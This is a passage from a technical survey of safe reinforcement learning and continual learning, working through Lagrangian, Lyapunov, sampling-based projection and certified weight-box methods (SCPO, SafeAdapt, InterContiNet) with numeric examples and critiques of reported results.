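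*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares updating the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety cost, to integral control, which reacts to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. PID versions add responses to the current error and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost, so that the controller can compensate for them. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

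A single Lagrange multiplier applies to the average cost of a whole run. Limiting the cost in each state requires a separate multiplier for every state, so a second network is needed to compute them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the usual update makes such a network oscillate severely. To address this, it adds a quadratic penalty, which acts before the multipliers have adjusted, and trains the multiplier network towards explicit targets.

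Very strict limits also cause problems. If the limit d is zero and costs can't be negative, the update can never lower the Lagrange multiplier. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports unstable training with a limit of zero, and very different results for learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Lagrangian methods are easy to add to an existing algorithm, but even a well-tuned multiplier doesn't guarantee that the policies run before training converges are safe.

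### Dividing the cost budget among states

A limit on the cost of a whole run doesn't say what the policy may do in a particular state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, divide it into one condition per state by means of a Lyapunov function. Berkenkamp and colleagues used such a function as a measure of height above a target. Here L(x) is a budget for the future cost from state x, and it must satisfy

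E[cost now + γL(next state)] ≤ L(x) in every state, and L(x₀) ≤ d at the start x₀.

Applying the first inequality at one step after another shows that the total expected cost is at most L(x₀), and so at most d.

The learner builds L from a policy that already meets the limit, usually the one from the previous update. If that policy's expected cost is 4 and the limit is 5, the cost can rise by 1. Dividing this equally across steps with γ = 0.99 allows 0.01 per step. In each state, the new policy may choose actions whose expected future cost is on average up to 0.01 above the old policy's. The discounted sum of these increases is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the new policy's expected cost is at most 5.

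If this condition held in every state, the limit would hold exactly, no matter how much the policy had changed. Nobody can check every state of a continuous system, so Chow and colleagues offer two approximations.

The first, θ-projection, acts on the weights. It replaces the condition in every state with a linear approximation of its average over sampled states. This gives the same constraint as CPO, and Chow and colleagues show that CPO without its step-shortening is a special case of their method. The exact guarantee is lost because averaging lets a gain in one state offset extra danger in another, and because the sample contains only states that the old policy visited.

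The second, a-projection, corrects each action before the robot carries it out. Suppose the old policy would apply a torque of 1, the network proposes 3, and each extra unit of torque adds 0.01 to the expected future cost. If that cost may rise by at most 0.01, the nearest permitted torque is 2. The correction has a simple formula when there is one limit, so Chow and colleagues build it into the network as a final layer and pass gradients through it during training. Unlike the filters of Gros and colleagues, this layer relies on a learned estimate of future cost.

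On simulated robots, both projections quickly brought the cost below its limit, while a Lagrangian learner's cost hovered around it. a-projection often learned faster than θ-projection and had fewer violations. In another simulation, a wheeled robot had to reach goals without using up a budget of collision energy. The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the alternatives, but every method ended training with an average collision cost above the limit.

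Chow and colleagues then ran the a-projection policy on a real 150-kilogram Fetch robot in an office. The robot covered 500 metres through narrow corridors, avoided walking people, and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation. They state that their algorithms have no provable safety guarantee, because the theory does not account for errors in the learned estimates.

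### Sampling the region around the weights

All of these methods need the gradient of the cost or an estimate of it. SCPO, the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao and Borrelli, 2025), needs only the results of safety tests. These results form a list, g(θ), in which each entry is zero or negative if the policy passes that test. For the parcel arm, one entry could be the greatest force in a test run minus the force the parcel can bear. The learner can measure g for any weights θ but has no formula for it.

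SCPO assumes that each entry of g is smooth near the current weights θₜ. For any change Δ up to some length,

|g(θₜ + Δ) − g(θₜ) − ∇g·Δ| ≤ (L/2)‖Δ‖².

Here L is a number, not a Lyapunov function, and limits how quickly the slope of g can change. A step is therefore certain to be safe if

g(θₜ) + ∇g·Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ 0.

This is CPO's linear condition with a margin for linearisation error. It is called an inner approximation because every step it permits is safe, though it may exclude some safe steps.

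In the two-weight network, g = 0.5 − w1·w2 and L = 1. From (1, 0.5), the permitted steps end in a disc of radius 1.12, which touches the boundary at the current weights and otherwise lies inside the safe region. Projecting the earlier step (0.1, −0.05) onto the disc changes it to (0.102, −0.045). The product of the weights is then 0.502, compared with 0.495 under the linear approximation.

The gradient ∇g is still unknown, so SCPO estimates it from recent trials. It stores m candidate changes Δ₁, …, Δₘ with their test results g₁, …, gₘ, and looks for a step that combines them:

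Δ = c₁Δ₁ + … + cₘΔₘ.

The difference gᵢ − g(θₜ) shows how the test result changes along Δᵢ, with an error of at most (L/2)‖Δᵢ‖². Adding a reserve for these errors gives the condition

(1 − Σcᵢ)g(θₜ) + Σcᵢgᵢ + (L/2)(‖Δ‖² + Σ|cᵢ|‖Δᵢ‖²) ≤ 0.

SCPO uses the combination closest to the ordinary gradient step among those that satisfy the constraint. Finding this combination is a convex problem whose size depends on the number of stored candidates and tests, not on the number of weights.

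Suppose the arm's peak force is 1 newton below the limit, and a proposed step of length 1 would raise it to 1 newton above. A straight line between the two measurements reaches the limit halfway. If the proposal is the only stored candidate, SCPO takes 37% of the step with L = 1 and 22% with L = 4.

### How safety passes from one update to the next

If the current policy is safe, setting every cᵢ to zero satisfies the condition, so the learner can always leave the weights unchanged. Any other choice that satisfies the condition also leads to safe weights. By induction, every later policy is safe if the first one is, provided the smoothness assumption holds and the measurements are exact.

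Cao and Borrelli build the starting policy from a conservative backup controller. They add a neural network's output to the controller's and set the network's last layer to zero, so the combined policy initially behaves exactly like the backup.

A nonzero projected step also lowers the loss if it is short enough. The permitted steps form a convex set that contains zero, so the projected step points at least partly in the direction of the gradient step, and shortening it never makes it unsafe. But when every useful combination of recent steps leads out of the region, the projected step is zero and learning stops. Cao and Borrelli call this conservativeness the method's main limitation, because the projection does not generate new directions.

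The argument depends on L, which nobody knows for a real network. SCPO uses the steepest slope between stored test results as its initial estimate of L, then increases the estimate exponentially when measurements contradict it. But that slope measures how fast g changes, while L concerns how fast the slope itself changes. Since g can be almost flat at all stored points and bend sharply just beyond them, the learner might discover that L was too small only after a measurement contradicted it.

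A metric may not be smooth if it is the worst result over many situations, because its slope jumps whenever a different situation becomes the worst. Keeping a separate entry in g for each situation avoids this but adds constraints.

### A curve and a sliding mass

In the first experiment, a network had to imitate

f(x) = sin x + sin 3x + sin 7x

without its output leaving the range from −1.4 to 1.4, although f itself does. SCPO started from a network that always output zero, and tested the limit at 64 evenly spaced points between −3 and 3. The trained network followed f where that was safe and levelled off at the limit. A network trained with a penalty of weight 1 did not stay strictly within the range, even though its learner had access to the gradient of g.

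In the second experiment, the controller moved a mass along a line by choosing an acceleration between −1 and 1 every 0.1 seconds. The position and velocity each had to stay between −15 and 15. The network learned to imitate a deliberately harmful expert, an aggressive controller with added noise.

Cao and Borrelli tested safety by comparing two options: taking one action from the new policy and then following the backup, or following the backup throughout. Let V(x) be the backup's total future cost from state x. Taking the new action first may raise this total by no more than a set allowance, which must be smaller than the cost of the present step. For example, if V is 50, the present cost is 5 and the allowance is 3, the backup's remaining cost at the next state is at most 50 + 3 − 5 = 48. V therefore falls at every step, so it is a Lyapunov function and proves that the mass comes to rest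 at its target.

Cao and Borrelli checked this condition on a grid of 50 × 50 states. The trained policy moved closer to the expert's behaviour and still brought the mass to its target from the states where the backup could, while the expert failed from some of them. They show this with one example trajectory and a plot of the regions from which each controller succeeds. They don't compare SCPO with another safe learning method on this task, so the experiment shows that SCPO can work but not how often it does or how much performance it gives up.

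### From tested cases to the environment

SCPO guarantees that a network passes its tests, but passing them does not guarantee safety in the environment. In the first experiment, neighbouring test points are about 0.095 apart. A network as steep as f, which rises by up to 11 units per unit of x, could exceed the limit by about 0.5 between two points and still pass. In the second experiment, the grid points are about 0.6 apart in both position and speed. A finer grid reduces the gaps, but ruling out violations between the points requires a proof about the network's behaviour there. Cao and Borrelli note that verification software cannot yet produce such proofs for deep networks.

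For more complicated machines, they suggest using a set of worst-case scenarios instead of a grid, but leave its design to future research. Their stability theorem also assumes a linear system without randomness. With random disturbances, a test run that stays within the force limit once may exceed it when repeated, and the stored results carry this error into every later projection.

Testing a proposed update can also be dangerous. SCPO measures g at the proposed weights before it projects them. This was harmless in the experiments because a known model supplied the results. On a real arm without such a model, engineers would have to run a policy that the projection may reject. The induction covers every policy the learner adopts, but not the candidates it tests.

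### When the load changes

Every local estimate reflects the conditions under which the learner collected its data. After a switch from one-kilogram to five-kilogram parcels, CPO and PCPO estimate the new cost from their next batch and can then start to recover. But the arm must collect that batch with its old policy, and in Achiam and colleagues' experiments a batch was at least 50,000 steps. A Lagrangian learner also starts with its old penalty weight. If that weight is too low for heavy parcels, violations continue until it has risen, and if it is too high, the arm may stop lifting.

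The Lyapunov method needs a policy that meets the limit under the new load. If heavier parcels raise the old policy's expected cost from 4 to 7, the spare budget becomes −2, or −0.02 per step. The new policy would then have to be better than the old one in every state. This is impossible in states where the old one already takes the best possible action, so the set of allowed policies is empty. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists such empty sets among the failures of projection methods. Chow and colleagues have a fallback update that only lowers the cost, as in CPO, but the policy remains unsafe until its cost is back within the limit.

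For SCPO, a heavier load can invalidate the backup controller as well as the stored tests. From position 0 and speed 5, the sliding mass stops at position 12.5 under full braking, within its limit of 15. With five times the mass and the same force, it would stop at 62.5, so no controller could keep it within the limit. The engineers would have to compute new safe states, find a backup controller for them and repeat the tests before the induction could start again.

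None of these methods automatically protects the old task, as Coursey and colleagues found with CPO. Engineers can add this protection to SCPO because g can contain any number of tests. If they keep the tests for one-kilogram parcels and add those for five-kilogram parcels, each update has to pass both sets. They need starting weights that pass both sets, and a model or simulator of every earlier load to repeat the old tests.

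## Can a whole region of network weights be proved safe?

SCPO has to run its safety tests on every new set of weights. With a certified region, someone proves once that every weight vector in the region is safe, and the learner can then move anywhere inside it without further tests. The parcel arm's engineers had this a priori guarantee with θ1 + θ2 ≤ 2. For a neural network, the proof can cover just a part of the safe region that has a convenient shape.

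### The largest safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who call an update rule δ-safe if the expected failure φ stays within δ whatever new data arrive, build such rules from what they call a locally invariant domain. This is a connected set T of weight vectors that contains the present weights θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Projecting each proposed update onto T makes any learning algorithm δ-safe, because the proof depends only on where the weights end up. The projection doesn't have to find the nearest point exactly, since every point of T is safe.

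If T contained only θ, the learner could never change the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest T. The best policy in a region is at least as good on the new task as the best policy in any smaller region inside it. Searching through all connected sets is intractable, so their algorithm considers only boxes, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit.

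Take the two-weight network, which outputs w1·w2·x and is safe as long as |w1·w2| ≤ 1, and suppose its weights are (1, 0.5). A box that extends by a on both sides of w1 and by b on both sides of w2 is safe if

(1 + a)(0.5 + b) ≤ 1.

The box's area is largest when a = 0.414 and b = 0.207, so w1 can range from 0.586 to 1.414 and w2 from 0.293 to 0.707. If the lower and upper limits can move separately, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow, the box can be about twelve times as large. It then runs from −1.414 to 1.414 in w1 and from −0.707 to 0.707 in w2, and contains every safe policy, though not every safe pair of weights.

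Projecting onto a box takes almost no computation. Each weight that exceeds a limit moves back to that limit, and the others stay the same. In the smaller box, the proposal (1.6, 0.4) becomes (1.414, 0.4). Because each weight moves independently, this clipping gives the nearest point even if the distance counts errors in some weights more than others. The mismatch that moved the parcel arm from (1.4, 0.6) to (2, 0) can't occur with a box unless the distance also links pairs of weights.

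### Pushing intervals through the network

A box contains infinitely many networks, so nobody can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation covers them all in one calculation by replacing each weight with the interval between its limits. To multiply two intervals, it takes the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends, so [0.9, 1.1] times [−2, 3] is [−2.2, 3.3]. To add intervals, it adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately. It applies an activation function that never decreases, such as max(0, x), to each end.

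Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for each output that contains the value produced by every network in the box. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once. If the outputs are scores for different actions and the network picks the highest, the box is safe in a given state when the lowest possible score of some safe action exceeds the highest possible score of every unsafe one. The width of an output's interval also limits how much any two networks in the box can differ on that output. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses this to bound how much changing a few training examples can alter a network's loss on a test input.

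*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) uses intervals to bound weights and inputs together, so its certificate covers every input in a range. This could cover the gaps between SCPO's test points, although wider input intervals give looser bounds. According to the same paper, averaging separately certified models may produce an unsafe one, because the average can fall outside both certified regions.

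For the two-weight network, the intervals are exact: the smaller box gives products from 0.17 to 1, and the network can produce all of them. They become too wide when one value affects the result along several paths. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0.9 and 1.1. It feeds a safe action's score with weight 1 and an unsafe action's score with weight 0.95. The safe action leads by

h − 0.95h = 0.05h,

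which is at least 0.045. But interval propagation treats the two scores separately. The safe score lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the unsafe one in [0.855, 1.045], so the smallest apparent lead is 0.9 − 1.045 = −0.145. That would require h to be 0.9 and 1.1 at the same time. The method can't certify this box, even though every network in it chooses the safe action. To get a certificate, the interval for h would have to shrink from 1 ± 0.1 to less than 1 ± 0.026.

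In this example, engineers could fix the calculation by subtracting the two output weights first and bounding 0.05h directly. However, the same loss of information occurs in the hidden layers, where values that depend on the same earlier units are combined. Anisimov and colleagues mention tighter methods, such as CROWN, that engineers could use instead, but these need more computation.

### Why early layers freeze

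The excess width grows from layer to layer. Suppose each unit sums 64 inputs of size 1, each weighted by 0.1 or −0.1, and all units are active. If every weight in the last layer can vary by r, each output can vary by 64r. If the weights one layer earlier vary by r instead, each hidden value can vary by 64r, and the next layer multiplies this by 64 × 0.1 = 6.4. For weights two layers before the last, the factor is 6.4², or about 41. Many of these errors would cancel in a real network, but the interval calculation adds them as if they all pushed in the same direction.

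A search for the largest box therefore gives wide intervals to the last layers and very narrow ones to the first. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a sufficiently deep network to be effectively frozen. The learner can then recombine the network's existing features but can hardly learn new ones.

Better software could tighten the intervals, but computing exact answers is probably infeasible for large networks in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies how hard it is to decide whether a network stays safe for every parameter value in a box. Ordinary verification fixes the weights and varies the input, so each layer multiplies unknown numbers by known ones. For networks with rectified linear units, this problem is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. When the weights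 vary, the network multiplies unknown numbers together. The problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers, which is at least as hard as the ordinary problem and probably harder.

Wurm proves that the jump in difficulty occurs even in networks without activation functions, such as the two-weight network. These networks are easy to verify when their weights are fixed, but verification becomes hard when the weights can vary, even within narrow boxes. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. It helps explain why practical certificates rely on bounds that are always valid but often too cautious.

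### Growing the box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large box with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the same device that puts a price on cost in constrained reinforcement learning. They look for the box that maximises

size of the box + λ(δ − B),

where B is the failure bound that interval propagation gives for the box, averaged over a set of examples. One step changes the limits of the box to increase this sum, and the next adjusts λ, which should rise when B exceeds δ and fall when it doesn't.

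In the two-weight network, suppose the search starts with a = b = 0.3 and measures the box's size by log a + log b. The largest product in the box is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, which exceeds the limit of 1, so λ rises and the box shrinks. Widening w2 raises the largest product by 1.3 per unit, while widening w1 raises it by 0.8, so the penalty is larger for w2. The search settles at a = 0.414 and b = 0.207, with λ about 3.4.

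λ rises only after a violation, as with a Lagrangian learner, but here the violation occurs in a calculation, so no robot runs with weights from a box that is still too large. Both of the paper's update equations have the wrong signs for its stated objective. As printed, they would shrink the box and lower λ when the bound exceeds δ. They would be correct if the objective were negated, as it is when minimising.

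The search needs a measure of failure that changes smoothly with the weights. Accuracy does not, so the search uses soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The last box may also break the limit slightly, because each step uses only a batch of the data. The algorithm therefore computes a separate certificate with the true accuracy when the search ends. The guarantee depends only on this final check, so the proof is valid even if a poor search can produce only a small box.

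A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one test by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the box was still growing after 1,000 search steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. They suggest that later steps widened the limits on weights that barely affect the output and kept the weights that mattered for the next task almost fixed. Their algorithm therefore saves several boxes during the search and certifies each one. After an update, it can project the weights onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the lowest loss on the current data.

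A few examples from the next task can also help shape the box. In a test with handwritten digits, accuracy on a second task was 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the team used such examples to choose which 82.5% of the weights to hold fixed, and the search then widened the limits of the rest. The best result without examples from the second task was about 39%. The examples affect only the shape of the box, so the certificate for the old task holds even if they are unrepresentative.

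### The forerunner that shrank its boxes

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already certified boxes of weights for continual learning, using an algorithm for image classifiers called InterContiNet. The algorithm gives each weight a centre and a radius. On each task, it trains the centres in the usual way and then holds them fixed. It sets the radii as large as the previous task's box permits, and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. For example, if the actual accuracy is 95.3% and the fraction is 95%, accuracy on the training examples is at least about 90.5% for any weights in the box.

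InterContiNet keeps later weights inside the box without projection. It writes each new centre as

W = W* + tanh(μ)·ε*,

where W* and ε* are the old centre and radius, and learns μ instead of W. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no value of μ can take the weight outside the box.

The main difference is in the search. InterContiNet starts with a box that may be unsafe and shrinks it until it meets the threshold, so it finds a valid box but does not look for the largest one. The shrinking is also hard to control. Across their experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues used learning rates for the radii from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this to loose interval bounds in larger networks. In their two-task timing test, their own method computed the safe region in 13 seconds and InterContiNet took 52.

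InterContiNet's results also show that certified performance can be far below actual performance. On images of clothing, the network kept more than 90% accuracy on its first task even when the guaranteed accuracy was only a twentieth of the original, though nothing ensured that it would stay above that guarantee's level. InterContiNet also can't handle batch normalisation, a common component that rescales values using running averages, because those averages can't be known in advance.

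### Does the sample support the proof?

Engineers usually want a guarantee for all the inputs a system will meet, but they can compute a certificate only from a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for the difference with Hoeffding's inequality. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the true average stays within δ with probability at least 1 − β if the average in a sample of N examples is at most

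δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the correction is 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the certificate must bound the error rate on the sample at 6.1% or less. With a single example, the correction is 1.22, so no result could certify anything. If φ has no upper limit, the method caps it, because the inequality requires a bounded quantity.

A learner may use any network in the box, so the correction has to cover all of them at once. It does if it is applied to the interval bound instead of one network's error. For each example, the interval bound is at least as large as the error of every network in the box, so its true average is at least as large as the true error of each network, including one that an adversary chooses later.

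This argument works only if the box was fixed before anyone drew the sample. Otherwise the box may be large because those examples happened to be easy. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out sample in their theory, but their printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute its region, so the correction doesn't apply to the resulting certificate. The certificate still proves that no permitted update can reduce accuracy on that dataset below the bound, but it doesn't prove this for new examples. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that InterContiNet's guarantees have the same limitation, since they too come from the training set.

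Engineers can restore the wider guarantee by splitting the data, as Thomas and colleagues do when they test new policies. One part is used to train the network and shape the box, and the other only to certify the box. If the learner can choose between ten saved boxes, the risk β has to cover all ten certificates. Dividing β equally among them raises the correction for 1,000 examples only from 0.039 to 0.051.

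Sampling causes a further problem for policies, because the robot may reach states with the new weights that are missing from a sample collected with the old ones. SafeAdapt, an algorithm by Anisimov and colleagues, avoids this problem by covering every state in which the policy could make a dangerous choice.

### From forbidden actions to a certificate

SafeAdapt starts with labels that mark an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its available actions is unsafe. The algorithm lists every safety-critical state with its safe actions and ignores the other states, where all actions are safe. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state.

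Checking which action is most probable gives a yes or no answer, which a gradient-based search can't use. SafeAdapt therefore adds up the probabilities of the safe actions in each critical state. If a state has m safe actions, their total probability must exceed

m/(m + 1).

At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(m + 1), and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(m + 1), so no unsafe action can be the most probable. For the whole task, SafeAdapt uses the threshold M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. On a grid with four moves, a critical state has at most three safe moves, so the threshold is at most 0.75.

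A policy can be safe even if the total probability of its safe actions is below the threshold. In an example from the paper's appendix, one safe action has a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions has 0.1875. The total for safe actions is below the threshold of 0.5, but the policy still chooses the safe one because it is the most probable. This contradicts part 4 of the paper's first proposition as printed, under which any policy below the threshold is unsafe. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorem, which relies only on totals above the threshold. The total proves that a policy is unsafe only if it is below 1/(1 + K − m), where K is the number of actions and m is the number of safe actions, which gives 0.2 in this example.

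Between the two thresholds, a policy with a higher safe total can still make a worse choice. Suppose the first two of three actions are safe. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the policy chooses a safe action. With 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the total rises to 0.61, but the policy chooses the unsafe action because it is now the most probable. A search that only increased the total could therefore make a policy unsafe, so SafeAdapt has to enforce the threshold.

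Sharpening the action probabilities can turn an inconclusive result into a certificate. Suppose a safe action has a probability of 0.4 and two unsafe ones have 0.3 each. Multiplying all scores by ten raises the safe action's probability to 0.90, above the threshold of 0.5. The actions keep the same ranking, so a certificate for the sharpened policy also covers the original policy's most probable action. In their experiments, Anisimov and colleagues adjust the sharpness until the original policy meets the threshold.

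The algorithm then looks for the half-widths α₁, …, αₚ that maximise

Σᵢ log αᵢ,

subject to the requirement that interval propagation keeps the safe total above the threshold in every critical state. Each αᵢ is the distance by which weight i may move in either direction. The search is the one that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed. While the policy learns the new task, SafeAdapt clips its weights to the box after every gradient step.

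The theorem states that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every critical state of the old task, at every stage of learning. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The numbers of states and actions are finite, so the algorithm can list every critical state.
2. Every critical state has at least one safe action.
3. The original policy exceeds the threshold, which is a stronger requirement than being safe.
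4. The deployed policy always takes its most probable action.

The guarantee has no sampling error, holds from any starting state of the old task, and requires no transition probabilities beyond what the labels contain. The original policy doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning alone. In the experiments, Anisimov and colleagues trained it further on the safety labels before computing the box.

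### Holes in the ice and poisoned apples

The SafeAdapt experiments used two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes move when the task changes. The network receives an input that identifies the task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, whose positions change, and the network receives no task identifier. The baselines included the original policy, plain fine-tuning with PPO, and fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The table gives averages over ten training runs.

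| Environment | Policy | Safe choices in old critical states | Safe trajectories on old task | Reward on old task | Reward on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
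| Poisoned Apple | Plain fine-tuning | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, all three adapted policies solved the new task, so SafeAdapt's restriction did not hurt performance there. Plain fine-tuning still made the right choice in 88% of the old critical states, but one wrong move on the path is enough to end an episode in a hole. Nine of its ten policies fell into a hole on the old task, and the tenth stayed safe but did not reach the goal. EWC kept six of ten policies safe, but its penalty does not guarantee safety, and the other four were unsafe.

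SafeAdapt's perfect safety score follows from the theorem, so the experiment is more informative about performance. The old-task reward of 0.90 is consistent with nine policies that still reached the old goal and one that avoided the holes but didn't reach it. The certificate only rules out unsafe actions, so a policy can stay safe but lose the ability to complete the old task.

Poisoned Apple gives a weaker demonstration because every method's trajectories were safe on the old task. The methods differed only in critical states that the tested paths did not visit, though those states could matter if the agent started somewhere else. SafeAdapt earned the same rewards as plain fine-tuning on both tasks, and both methods lost more than half of the original policy's reward on the old task. EWC's averages and their spread are consistent with nine runs that performed like plain fine-tuning and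 one that kept its old behaviour, so its lower reward on the new task may come from a single run that failed to adapt.

Anisimov and colleagues also enlarged the lake while keeping the network size the same. On the 8×8 version, plain fine-tuning made safe choices in only 49% of the old critical states and completed no safe trajectories. EWC made safe choices in 79% of those states, and 12% of its trajectories were safe. SafeAdapt stayed at 100% on both measures, but its reward on the new task fell to 0.88, while the other two methods kept a perfect 1.00. On the 4×4 and 6×6 versions, SafeAdapt also solved the new task every time.

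These averages and their standard deviations fit eight runs, not the ten that the paper reports. Each run in this task either succeeds or fails, so ten runs can't average 0.88 or 0.12. Eight runs would mean that SafeAdapt failed once on the new task, which is too little evidence to tell whether larger environments make the box too restrictive.

### What the box leaves out

Engineers who can label every unsafe action could block those actions with a filter at run time. On these grids, a table of forbidden moves would keep the old task just as safe without restricting the weights. The case for SafeAdapt is therefore stronger when the labels are available during training but not on the deployed machine, or when the engineers don't want the policy to depend on a filter that could fail. The experiments don't compare SafeAdapt with a filter.

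The theorem also doesn't cover actions that the policy samples at random. In the state where a safe action has a probability of 0.4 and two unsafe ones have 0.3 each, the most probable action is safe, but a policy that samples its actions makes an unsafe choice 60% of the time. PPO samples actions while it learns, so if it practised on the old task, the agent could still fall into a hole, even with weights inside the box.

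Engineers can list every critical state in a finite grid, but the parcel arm's angle and speed vary continuously. Engineers could divide these ranges into small cells and give the network each cell as an interval, which would cover the states between grid points. But the bounds would become looser, and the number of cells would grow rapidly with each additional joint. For dangers that build up over several steps, Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a filter that looks further ahead.

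Even a valid box may exclude every good policy for the new task. SafeAdapt's boxes extend equally far on both sides of the original weights, so in the two-weight network w1·w2 can range only from 0.17 to 1. If the new task needs a product of −0.5, clipping will prevent the learner from reaching the right policy, even though that policy is safe for the old task. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good performance on the old task or protect the learner from the holes in the new lake.

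## What happens to the safe region over many tasks?

SafeAdapt's certificate protects one old task while the policy learns one new one. A deployed policy may meet dozens of tasks, each with its own safety constraint. To satisfy all of them, its weights must lie in the safe region of every task at once, which means in the intersection

K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₜ.

A new task can shrink this intersection or leave it unchanged, but it can never enlarge it.

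The intersection can also become empty. The parcel arm stays within its force limit for light parcels if θ1 + θ2 ≤ 2. Suppose it also needs θ1 ≥ 1.2 to keep heavy parcels from sagging onto the belt, and θ2 ≥ 1 to avoid spilling open boxes. Any two of these conditions can be met together, but no gains satisfy all three, because 1.2 + 1 is more than 2. Comparing each new task with each old one would not reveal the conflict.

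Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) prove in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* that an algorithm that never forgets has to find points in the intersection of the tasks' safe regions. This is NP-hard for regions of arbitrary shape, so nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. The algorithm generally also needs a perfect memory of what earlier tasks allow. The next region may overlap the current intersection in only one small corner, and the algorithm cannot move there if it has lost the information that the corner is safe. This helps to explain why methods that store old examples tend to forget less than penalties such as EWC. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) avoids the NP-hardness by assuming that all tasks share a best solution. If they don't, learning every task perfectly without forgetting is impossible.

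Certified boxes make the intersection easy to compute. To intersect two boxes, the learner keeps the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each weight. The result is also a box, so storing it takes only two numbers per weight, however many tasks it covers. But the learner gives up every safe weight vector outside the boxes, and the intersection can become empty while safe policies still exist.

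Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues train each new task inside the current box, compute a new box around the resulting weights, and intersect the two. The intersection contains at least those weights, unless they fail the new task's own requirement. In that case no new box exists, and the algorithm stops and returns the current weights. As printed, the algorithm checks the first task's box, which never changes, but it should presumably check the current one. A more likely problem is that the box isn't empty but is too narrow for further learning.

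### How much room is left

Suppose each new task leaves 90% of the box's width. After ten tasks, a weight can move across 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of its original range. Measured by volume, the loss looks far worse. In a box with 100 weights, a single cut of 10% in every direction leaves

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003%

of the volume. Yet the learner can still move every weight nine tenths as far as before. Volume multiplies all the widths together, so it falls to zero if just one weight becomes fixed, even when the other 99 are free. For this reason Wołczyk and colleagues, who developed InterContiNet, track the sum of the widths instead.

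Either measure can also understate the loss. If 100 weights have equally wide ranges, halving one range leaves half the volume and 99.5% of the summed widths. If the next task needs that weight to move further, the safe region may contain no good policy for that task. But if the weights can still move in the directions that matter for later tasks, the learner loses little, however small the volume becomes.

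On images of clothing, InterContiNet's boxes shrank faster when Wołczyk and colleagues required a higher guaranteed accuracy, but some room remained after five tasks even at the strictest setting. On 20 tasks with photographs, the network was still learning at the end and performed about as well as methods that penalise weight changes. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that a very long sequence, or one designed to cause problems, could leave no room.

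### Five tasks in a row

The longest tests of certified regions use image classifiers, not policies. Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, one odd and one even. Researchers use it in three settings:

- **Task named:** the network receives a label for the current pair and only has to choose between its two digits.
- **Domain changes:** the network always has to separate odd from even, but each task brings new digits.
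- **Classes added:** the network has to pick the right digit from all those it has met so far, without a task label.

Split-CIFAR does the same with small photographs of animals and vehicles. Wołczyk and colleagues' results show how much harder some settings are than others. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over all five tasks after the network has learned the last one. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the network to reproduce its old outputs on the new task's images.

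| Method | MNIST: task named | MNIST: domain changes | MNIST: classes added | CIFAR: task named | CIFAR: domain changes | CIFAR: classes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 15.6 |
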